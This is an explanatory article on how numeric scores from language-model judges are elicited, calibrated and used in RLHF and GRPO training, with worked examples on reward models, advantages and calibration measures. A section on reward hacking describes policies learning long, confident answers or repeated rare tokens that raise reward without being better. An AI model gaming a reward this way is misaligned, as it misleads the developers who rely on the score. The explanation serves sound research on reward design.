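# Numeric scores from language-model judges: how they are elicited, calibrated and corrected for bias

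## Background: reward models, AI feedback and language-model judges

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses another model's answers. It can choose between two answers or give a single answer a numeric score, such as 7 out of 10. Developers use these judgments to compare finished models, filter training data and train new models. In training, the score can serve directly as the reward, the quantity that training is meant to increase, so any quirk in the judge's scoring can carry over to the new model.

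Language models, judges included, work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw value $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts these values into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax takes the exponential of each raw value, which makes it positive, and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1. With only two candidate tokens, at raw values of 2 and 0, the softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Training changes the parameters used to compute the raw values, which changes the probability of every answer the model could write.

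Training on a reward runs as a loop. The policy, which is the model under training, writes answers to a batch of prompts. Something scores those answers: a person, an answer key, a program or another model. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils a whole family of algorithms down to one expression, which for a complete answer reads

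$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely, and $\Psi$ is a score for the answer's quality. The update moves the parameters in that direction if $\Psi$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The answer's quality affects the update only through $\Psi$.

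### From pairs of answers to a reward

Condolence letters and summaries can't be scored against an answer key, as arithmetic can. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns the reward from people's judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that RLHF could work on Atari games and simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose approach later work on language models followed.

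OpenAI made the starting model for InstructGPT by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by labellers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking nine answers yields 36 preference labels, each recording which of two answers the labeller preferred.

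The researchers then fitted a reward model to those labels. A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and an answer. To connect that number to the labels, the standard method borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. It makes the probability that a labeller picks answer $y_A$ over $y_B$ depend on the gap between their scores:

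$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Elo ratings in chess follow the same idea, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the rating gap between two players gives the odds of a win. Fitting the reward model means making the labels as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising this loss over all pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

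$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point below the rejected one, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting procedure raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other.

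The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Adding 5 to every score therefore leaves it unchanged, which is why OpenAI shifted its reward model's output after training so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the loss would also stay the same if 5 were added to all the scores for one prompt and subtracted from all the scores for another. A reward of 2 is therefore not guaranteed to represent the same answer quality on different prompts.

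Human preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues included a 10% chance of a random response in their model of human choices, because they assumed that people make some mistakes however large the difference between the options.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy starts as a copy of the starting model, writes answers to fresh prompts and receives the reward model's score for each, minus a penalty for drift:

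$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference to write an answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and practitioners call the whole term the KL penalty.

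### Reward hacking

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns to produce answers that raise the reward without being better. Lambert gives two examples: long, confident answers that score well but help no more than short ones, and rare tokens that the policy repeats because an accident of the reward model's training gave them a high score. The wider pattern, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls, is called over-optimisation.

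An over-optimised policy scores higher even on new prompts, but the higher score no longer reflects progress towards the goal. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An Anthropic experiment that Lambert reproduces shows over-optimisation happening. The researchers split a set of preference data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half, then trained a policy against the first model and used the second only as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This check probably understates the problem, since two reward models fitted to the same kind of data can share a mistake.

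A heavier KL penalty slows over-optimisation, and so does fresh feedback. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward. Lambert argues that RLHF can reduce over-optimisation but never fully remove it, because a learned reward is always an approximation.

### A judge in place of the labeller

Human preference labels are slow and expensive to collect. By Lambert's figures, as of 2026, one label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a strong language model can supply one for less than a cent. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses labels from a language model. The term comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. The model did the same task as a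 crowdworker, in multiple-choice form, and the rest of the pipeline was unchanged.

That project mixed the two kinds of feedback, so its results don't show how they compare. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared them directly, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge and a much smaller model as the policy. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for the RLHF policy. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. RLAIF did better on harmlessness, with evaluators rating 88% of its policy's replies harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. Both trained policies wrote longer answers than the starting model, which may have swayed the evaluators, but their advantage over it remained after a correction for length.

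A language-model judge is not equivalent to a panel of people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. That consistency may not make up for the added bias in training, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of labels, whereas the policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

The judgment can take two forms. Suppose the prompt is "Why does the Moon have phases?" and there are two answers. The first is "As the Moon circles the Earth, we see different amounts of its sunlit half." The second is "The Earth's shadow covers part of it," which is wrong because it describes a lunar eclipse.

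For a pairwise choice, the judge receives the question, both answers and an instruction to reply "1" or "2" for the better one. A developer can use the reply as the label. Lee and colleagues instead take the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and apply a softmax. If these are −0.2 and −2.4, the result is 0.90 for the first answer and 0.10 for the second, a soft label that also records how strong the preference was. A reward model can learn from soft labels with the same kind of loss as before.

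For a pointwise score, the judge receives the question and one answer, with an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 10. It might give the first answer a 9 and, in a separate call, the second a 3. These scores rank the two answers and also rate each one. A pairwise judge only picks the better answer, and would pick one even if both were wrong.

A pointwise score also allows a shorter pipeline, because the policy can train on the judge's score without a reward model. Lee and colleagues tried this as well, using as the reward the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. One advantage is avoiding a reward model that becomes outdated, since it learns from the starting model's answers and the policy's answers become less similar to those during training.

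### From several scores to a training signal

A raw score makes a poor $\Psi$. On a scale from 1 to 10 every score is positive, so every answer, good or bad, would get a push upwards. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy does on that prompt anyway, and call the remainder the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, learns its baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

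$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the Moon question and the judge scores them 9, 6, 6 and 3. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.1.

| Answer | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +3 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | −1.41 |

GRPO makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the fourth less likely, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The two middling answers affect the update only through the KL penalty, which GRPO adds to the loss rather than to the reward. GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on how much credit a single update can gain by changing a token's probability.

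If the judge had scored all four answers one point higher, the average would also have risen by one point and the advantages would be the same. *DeepSeekMath* presents this use of relative scores as a good match for reward models, which also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in score. If the scores are 6, 6, 6 and 7, the average is 6.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the last answer's advantage is +1.73. This one-point lead counts for more than the three-point lead in the first group. That is useful if the extra point reflects real quality, but if the judge could just as well have given a 6, chance produces a large update to the policy. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so the lead counts as 0.75, compared with 3 in the first group. The variant has a drawback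 when only one answer in a group is right, because the division would have amplified a rare success from which the policy could learn.

### Why ask for a number, and why people gave choices

GRPO needs a score for each answer, which a pointwise judge can supply in one call. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model. A pointwise judge would need 64 calls to score such a group, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. Tournaments and other shortcuts reduce the number of comparisons, but the number of pointwise calls grows only linearly with the number of answers.

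Numeric scores also let a developer who wants only good answers for a training set discard everything below a threshold, such as 8, whereas a list of winners from pairwise comparisons may include the better of two bad answers. In the harmlessness experiment of Lee and colleagues, so many replies were equally safe that ranking them made little sense, so the researchers had human evaluators rate each one separately. Scores could also allow comparison across prompts, for instance to find the questions on which a policy does worst, but only if an 8 for a poem means something similar to an 8 for a proof.

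When collecting feedback from people, the field mostly asked for comparisons rather than scores. An early system called TAMER had humans score an agent's actions, but Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips. They found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted. Their contractors, who had only a sentence or two of instructions, answered a typical query in three to five seconds. With comparisons, labellers don't have to decide what a 7 means or apply that standard consistently over hundreds of items.

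Later projects collected ratings, but seldom as the main training signal. InstructGPT's labellers rated overall quality from 1 to 7 when evaluating the finished models, but researchers trained the reward model on rankings. According to Lambert, rankings are still the common choice for training, and ratings are often kept as extra information. In principle the algorithms can use either, and *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats a preference label and a scalar score as two kinds of feedback within one framework.

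Language-model judges have revived interest in numeric scores, partly through rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning on rubric scores has brought meaningful gains in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality, where prompts often have no single answer that a program could check. Some rubrics give each criterion a weight, but a rubric alone does not ensure that a score means the same thing from one answer to the next.

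## What it means for a score to be calibrated, and when training depends on it

A score is calibrated when its value matches what that value is supposed to represent on a stated scale. Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a judge can have one without the others. Whether the difference matters depends on how the score is used, because some training methods cancel errors that would badly distort training with other methods.

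### Three meanings of "calibrated"

The strictest meaning applies to scores that are probabilities. Suppose a judge reports a probability $f(x)$ that an answer is correct, and let $y$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the standard definition:

$$P\big(y=1 \mid f(x)=p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

When a judge is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct. If only half are, the judge is overconfident at that level. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, want rewards to meet the same standard and to keep meeting it as the policy changes.

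Many scores are not probabilities, though. A 4 out of 5 for clarity doesn't mean that anything will happen 80% of the time. Such scores are usually called calibrated when their average and spread match those of human scores. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge and three human raters applied the same rubrics to work that participants had produced with AI help. The judge gave work done with GPT models an average of 3.85, against 3.52 from people, and work done with Claude models 3.56, against 3.40. It was lenient towards both groups but more so towards the GPT work, so a gap of 0.12 between them in the human ratings became 0.29 in the judge's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) predicts that judges compress the spread of scores on subjective rubrics, as a judge would if it gave only 3s and 4s where people use the whole scale.

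In the third sense, calibrated scores are comparable, so a given score stands for the same quality on every prompt and, ideally, from every judge. Scores fitted to comparisons aren't comparable across prompts by default, because adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this in search, where a judge scores documents for their relevance to a query. The judge first compared documents within each query, then answered the same five yes/no questions about every document. The researchers used those answers to fit a shift and a stretch for each query's scores. The stretch ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th, so the same gap in raw scores could stand for a difference in relevance about three times as large on one query as on another.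 The correction kept the order of documents within each query but raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795.

Scores from different judges may not be comparable, even when the judges are two versions of one model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a different, specific rationale for each.

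A judge can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to ten algebra answers, nine of which are right, and to ten geometry answers, five of which are right. Fourteen of the twenty are right, so 0.7 is a correct probability over the whole set. But answers scored 0.7 are right 90% of the time in algebra and 50% of the time in geometry, so the scores aren't comparable across subjects. Or suppose people rate three answers 5, 3 and 1, and the judge rates the same answers 1, 3 and 5. The judge's ratings have the same average and spread as the human ratings but put the answers in the opposite order.

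### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The usual measure of the first property is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b\big|$$

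Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a judge scores ten answers at 0.8 and five of them are correct. All ten fall in one bin, where the average score is 0.8 and the fraction correct is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.3.

The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, the squared difference between the judge's probability $p$ and the actual outcome $y$, so lower is better. In the same example, each right answer scores $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and each wrong one $0.8^2 = 0.64$, for an average of 0.34. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. In Roitman's example, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while overstating it as 0.9 or hedging at 0.5 gives 0.25.

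AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A judge that gives every answer 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

If the judge instead gives all ten answers 0.5, its calibration error is zero, because half of them are right, and its Brier score improves to 0.25. But its scores still don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC stays at 0.5. A third judge, which gives 0.8 to every right answer and 0.6 to every wrong one, separates them perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

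| Scores given to ten answers, five of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to all | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to all | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 to right answers, 0.6 to wrong ones | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |

The third judge has the worst calibration error of the three but is the only one worth training on. Its ECE also depends on the bins, and would be 0.20 if 0.6 and 0.8 fell in the same one. The Brier score ranks the three judges correctly because it measures both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separation, plus a term that depends only on the share of right answers in the set. This gives 0.09 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.34 for the first judge and 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.20 for the third, where lower is better. Agnihotri and Kapoor report calibration error but do not use it to choose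 between methods, because a judge can bring it to zero by always giving the base rate.

Measures of ranking can also mislead if they pool answers to different prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, but this dropped to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts. The scores mostly reflected which prompts tended to get good answers, and were much less informative about which answer to a given prompt was best. Picking the judge's top-scored answer out of four achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved.

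### The target when raters disagree

All of these measures require knowing which answers are right. For helpfulness or tone, there may be no correct label, only raters who disagree. If seven raters in ten call an answer helpful, a majority vote records it as helpful and discards the disagreement. A judge that reports 0.7 for a hundred such answers then appears underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.3, even though its score exactly matches the share of raters who called each answer helpful.

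Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this happens with real data. For each sentence pair in their dataset, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. A classifier that reproduces the vote shares perfectly has an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, scored 0.14, which looks better. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw values by a constant before the softmax. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, so most of the apparent gain in calibration did not reflect a closer match to human judgments.

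Their remedy is to use each item's distribution of human ratings as the target. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies that idea to judges that compare two answers, A and B. The target is the probability that a rater drawn at random from a stated population prefers B. A judge that matches this probability on every pair is calibrated, because raters will pick B 80% of the time among the pairs it scores at 0.8. But a calibrated judge may not match the probability on every pair, as the judge that always outputs 0.5 shows.

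They trained two small models to do this, using two methods. The first was imitation of vote shares, with ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs. The second was reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each, where the judge received a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$ for reporting probability $p$ when the label was $y$. One label per pair is enough because the Brier score is proper, meaning that the average reward over many votes is highest when $p$ equals the true share. Reinforcement learning worked better for the same number of labels. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the judge, its mean squared error against the vote shares was 0.076, compared with 0.097 for imitation and 0.116 for the untrained model's token probabilities. Temperature scaling did slightly better than reinforcement learning on calibration error (0.083 against 0.088) and slightly worse on mean squared error (0.084 against 0.076).

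A large caveat is that most of the "raters" were Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 human-labelled comparisons, where the same Gemma judge agreed with the majority vote of three annotators 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the judge often picks the option most annotators preferred, but not whether its probabilities match how real people split.

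The same approach extends to pointwise scores. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) compares the share of annotators who gave each rating with the probability the judge assigns to it. This keeps information that an average loses, such as whether the annotators agreed. Five ratings of 1 and five of 5 have the same average as ten ratings of 3.

The rival view is that each answer has one true score, which raters measure with some error. *Rating the Raters* (2026) takes this view and uses Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, to estimate one value for each online comment while allowing for differences between raters. Over 5,990 comments, the values estimated from people alone and those from language models alone had a correlation of 0.92, which is hard to explain unless both groups were responding to much the same thing. But there were also clear interactions between raters and questions,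 meaning that some raters were harsher on particular questions than their general severity would predict. Schmidt and colleagues also assume a single relevance value per document. Their calibrated score has a correlation of 0.79 with the average human grade, about the same as a second panel of annotators (0.77).

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, think disagreement among raters is only partly error. Raters make careless mistakes, they interpret the question differently, and they sometimes have to choose one option when two seem reasonable. A judge should reproduce only the differences in interpretation, so raw vote shares are not a clean target either. When the researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the model selected by the usual agreement check performed 34% worse than the one selected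 after allowing for these different causes of disagreement. Ratings also depend on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between pools of annotators on individual items.

For a question with an answer key, the two views coincide because competent raters should agree on the label. For subjective qualities, the distribution is the safer target because it doesn't assume that raters agree, but it only makes sense for a named population. Reinforcement learning eventually needs one number, so a developer has to choose a summary of the distribution, such as the average rating or the share of raters above some bar. The final score in Schmidt and colleagues can be read as the second kind of summary, the chance that one annotator would call a document useful or better. Read that way, its calibration error against 7,080 human grades was 0.054.

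### Which errors reach the policy

A judge can miss its target by a wide margin without affecting training, because many methods use only the differences between scores. Let $q_{x,i}$ be the score that answer $i$ to prompt $x$ ought to get. The judge's actual score can then be written as

$$s_{x,i} = a\,q_{x,i} + c + b_x + e_{x,i}$$

The constant $c$ is a shift that applies to every answer, as with a judge that is lenient across the board. The term $b_x$ is a shift for one prompt: perhaps the judge is kinder to poems than to proofs. The factor $a$, which is greater than zero, stretches or squeezes the scale. And $e_{x,i}$ is an error that depends on the answer itself, for instance because it is long. Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt gives

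$$s_{x,i} - s_{x,j} = a\,(q_{x,i} - q_{x,j}) + (e_{x,i} - e_{x,j})$$

Both shifts have gone. What happens to the other two terms depends on the method.

The simplest method turns scores into pairs, with the higher-scored answer as the chosen one. Only the sign of the difference matters, so the stretch drops out as well. An answer-dependent error changes the label if it is large enough to reverse the order. (If the developer keeps only pairs with a gap of at least 2 points, say, the stretch matters again, because it determines which pairs qualify.)

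Bradley–Terry training on soft labels preserves the size of the difference between two scores. The label is $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, and the reward model learns to reproduce it. Doubling the scale turns a one-point gap into a two-point gap and a label of 0.73 into 0.88, so the reward model's scores are stretched too. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) proves that when each judge has its own sensitivity, choice probabilities determine the scores only up to a shift and a scale, so choices alone can't reveal the stretching. *OSCAR* (2026), which ranks models from judges' comparisons, fixes the shift and scale by convention, making the scores sum to zero and setting one judge's sensitivity to 1.

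GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes both shifts for the same reason. If it then divides by the group's standard deviation, the stretch cancels too. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the short proof. With $b$ standing for both shifts together and no answer-dependent error, the average becomes $a\bar q + b$, the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma_q$, and

$$\frac{(a q_i + b) - (a\bar q + b)}{a\,\sigma_q} = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q}$$

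*ViRA* (2026), on training visual agents, points out that this holds even if every group has a different shift and a different stretch.

Without the division, the stretch stays in the advantage. If it is the same for every prompt, it acts much like a change in the learning rate and also changes the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. If it varies between prompts, the prompts with the most stretched scores dominate the update. If the threefold variation that Schmidt and colleagues found occurred in a reward, some prompts would get three times the weight of others for no good reason. Sometimes a developer wants such weights. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) deliberately scales rewards by prompt, and notes that for right-or-wrong rewards the scaling only has an effect if GRPO skips the division.

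Training a model by regression to predict the judge's scores does not cancel any errors in those scores, and neither does applying a fixed threshold, such as keeping every answer that scores at least 8.

| Distortion | Pairs from score order | Bradley–Terry on soft labels | GRPO with division | GRPO without division | Regression or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift for all answers | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Remains |
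| A shift per prompt | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Remains |
| A stretch of the scale | Cancels | Labels too strong or too weak | Cancels | Scales the update | Remains |
| An error tied to the answer | Reverses pairs if large enough | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

In this example, three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, deserve scores of 3, 2 and 1. The label is the soft label for A over C, and the advantages are listed in the order A, B, C.

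| Judge's scores | Label | Advantages with division | Advantages without division | Kept at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 (correct) | 0.88 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1, 0, −1 | A |
| 4, 3, 2 (shifted by 1) | 0.88 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1, 0, −1 | A and B |
| 6, 4, 2 (doubled) | 0.98 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +2, 0, −2 | A and B |
| 3, 2, 4 (C overrated by 3) | 0.27 | 0, −1.22, +1.22 | 0, −1, +1 | A and C |

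The second row is the same whether the judge is lenient on every prompt or only on this one. But the leniency cancels only if the scale has room for the raised scores. On a scale that stops at 10, a judge that is two points too generous gives 10 to answers that deserve 8, 9 and 10, and the differences between them are lost.

In the last row, the judge scored A and B correctly, but their advantages still changed because C's inflated score raised the group's average. A lost all its credit, and B went from neutral to heavily penalised. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, observed this spillover with a real grader by having it score the same groups of answers twice. A change in one answer's score shifted the advantages of the whole group, and the two sets of scores sometimes produced parameter updates that pointed in partly opposite directions.

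Dividing by the standard deviation limits the damage from one huge error, but the differences between the other answers' advantages then shrink towards zero. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that a single wildly wrong reward can never give its answer an advantage beyond $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. In a group of eight where one answer is vastly overrated, its advantage approaches +2.65 and the other seven all approach −0.38, whether those answers are good or bad.

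By contrast, the division magnifies small errors more as groups grow. *ViRA* calculates that if eleven of twelve answers have the same reward and the twelfth has a lower one, the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.32 however small the difference, while a plainly wrong answer in a group that is half right gets only −1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect in AI agents, where a minor bonus meant to guide the agent can determine the whole update when every attempt at a task fails.

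Some developers skip the division for this reason. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a judge with GRPO on a reward that includes calibration. In 78% of groups, all the sampled judgments picked the same side and differed only slightly in calibration, so the developers left out the division to avoid amplifying those small differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores, so GRPO gets no more information from them than from a list of winners.

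### What an order-preserving correction can change

Many calibration methods apply the same increasing function to every score. Platt scaling does this by fitting a two-parameter curve to labelled examples, and temperature scaling does it when the score is the probability of one of two options. These corrections can make the scores far more accurate, but they never change which of two answers scores higher.

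The correction therefore has no effect on training that uses pairs built from score order. The pairs stay the same, so the reward model and the policy do too. Choosing the best of several answers is also unaffected. In a search experiment, Schmidt and colleagues compared their calibrated scores with a plain sigmoid of the raw scores, as predictions of the judge's own yes/no answers. Calibration error fell from 0.371 to 0.017, but the order of the documents within each query did not change.

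Calibration matters almost as little for GRPO with division by the standard deviation. A straight-line correction cancels exactly, but a curved one changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose an overconfident judge gives three answers 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and temperature scaling with a constant of 2 turns these into 0.91, 0.81 and 0.55. The advantages change from +0.82, +0.59 and −1.41 to +1.00, +0.37 and −1.37. The middle answer gets less credit, but the order and signs stay the same. Whether this produces a better policy has to be tested.

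Fixed thresholds, regression and GRPO without division stand to gain the most from calibration. A threshold of 0.8 selects different answers once a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability. Calibration also gives regression a better target. GRPO without division weights prompts more sensibly if the correction puts scores from different prompts on a common scale, which is why Agnihotri and Kapoor pair their calibrated reward with that variant.

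An increasing function can't break ties either, because it maps equal scores to equal scores. This is a serious limit for judges that use few distinct numbers. The judge Landesberg studied could give scores from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it tied on 67% of comparisons between similar candidates.

A function of the score alone also cannot remove an error that depends on the answer. If a padded answer and a better, shorter one both get an 8, the function gives them the same corrected score. Zhang and Yang ran into this limit when they tried to map an old judge's scores onto a new version's. A single increasing function for all proposals corrected the average but explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. They class the change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 as mainly a shift, yet it replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%. A pure shift would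 have replaced none, so either the new version judged particular proposals differently or scoring noise changed their ranks.

The harm an answer-dependent error does in training depends on its pattern. If all the answers in a group are equally long, an error tied to length is the same for each and cancels like any other shift. If the error varies randomly between calls, it slows learning but partly averages out over many updates. The error is most harmful when it is tied to a feature that varies within the group and that the policy can learn to produce. Every training method compared above can then reward the policy for producing more of that feature, and recalibrating the scale won't prevent this.

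## Ways to get a number out of a judge

Recalibration can't separate two answers that have the same score, but a different readout from the same judge often can. A readout is the procedure that turns the judge's output into a score, and the simplest readouts throw away much of what the judge has computed. Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 10 and assigns these probabilities to the possible scores:

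| Answer | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7 | 7.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7 | 7.4 |

The judge rates B slightly higher, but only some readouts show it.

### Written numbers and their averages

The usual method is to take the number the judge writes. This works with any model, even one that returns only text, and takes one call per answer. If the judge always writes its most likely token, A and B both get a 7. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, B scores higher 41.5% of the time, A scores higher 19% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time.

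Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, attributed the ties to two patterns in the scores GPT models gave to summaries and dialogue. One score often dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Ties matter most when a developer wants the single best answer. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each prompt, at least two tied for the top score 99% of the time, so the choice between them was random.

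A developer who can see a judge's text but not its token probabilities can ask for several scores and average them. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4, whose token probabilities were unavailable at the time. They drew 20 scores per answer at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) describes the same procedure.

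The average approaches the expected score slowly, because its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Answer A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, so an average of 20 is typically off by about 0.16. With 20 samples per answer, B's average fails to exceed A's about 9% of the time, and with 50 samples, about 1% of the time. Sampling 20 scores for each answer in a GRPO group of 64 requires 1,280 scores for a single prompt.

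### The expected score

If the judge's token probabilities are available, one call gives the average exactly. For possible scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with probabilities $p(s_i)$, G-Eval computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

The probability-weighted average score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1 for answer A and 0.05 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.45 × 8 = 7.4 for answer B. The judge needs to generate only one token, because the probabilities of all possible scores are available at the position where it would write its score.

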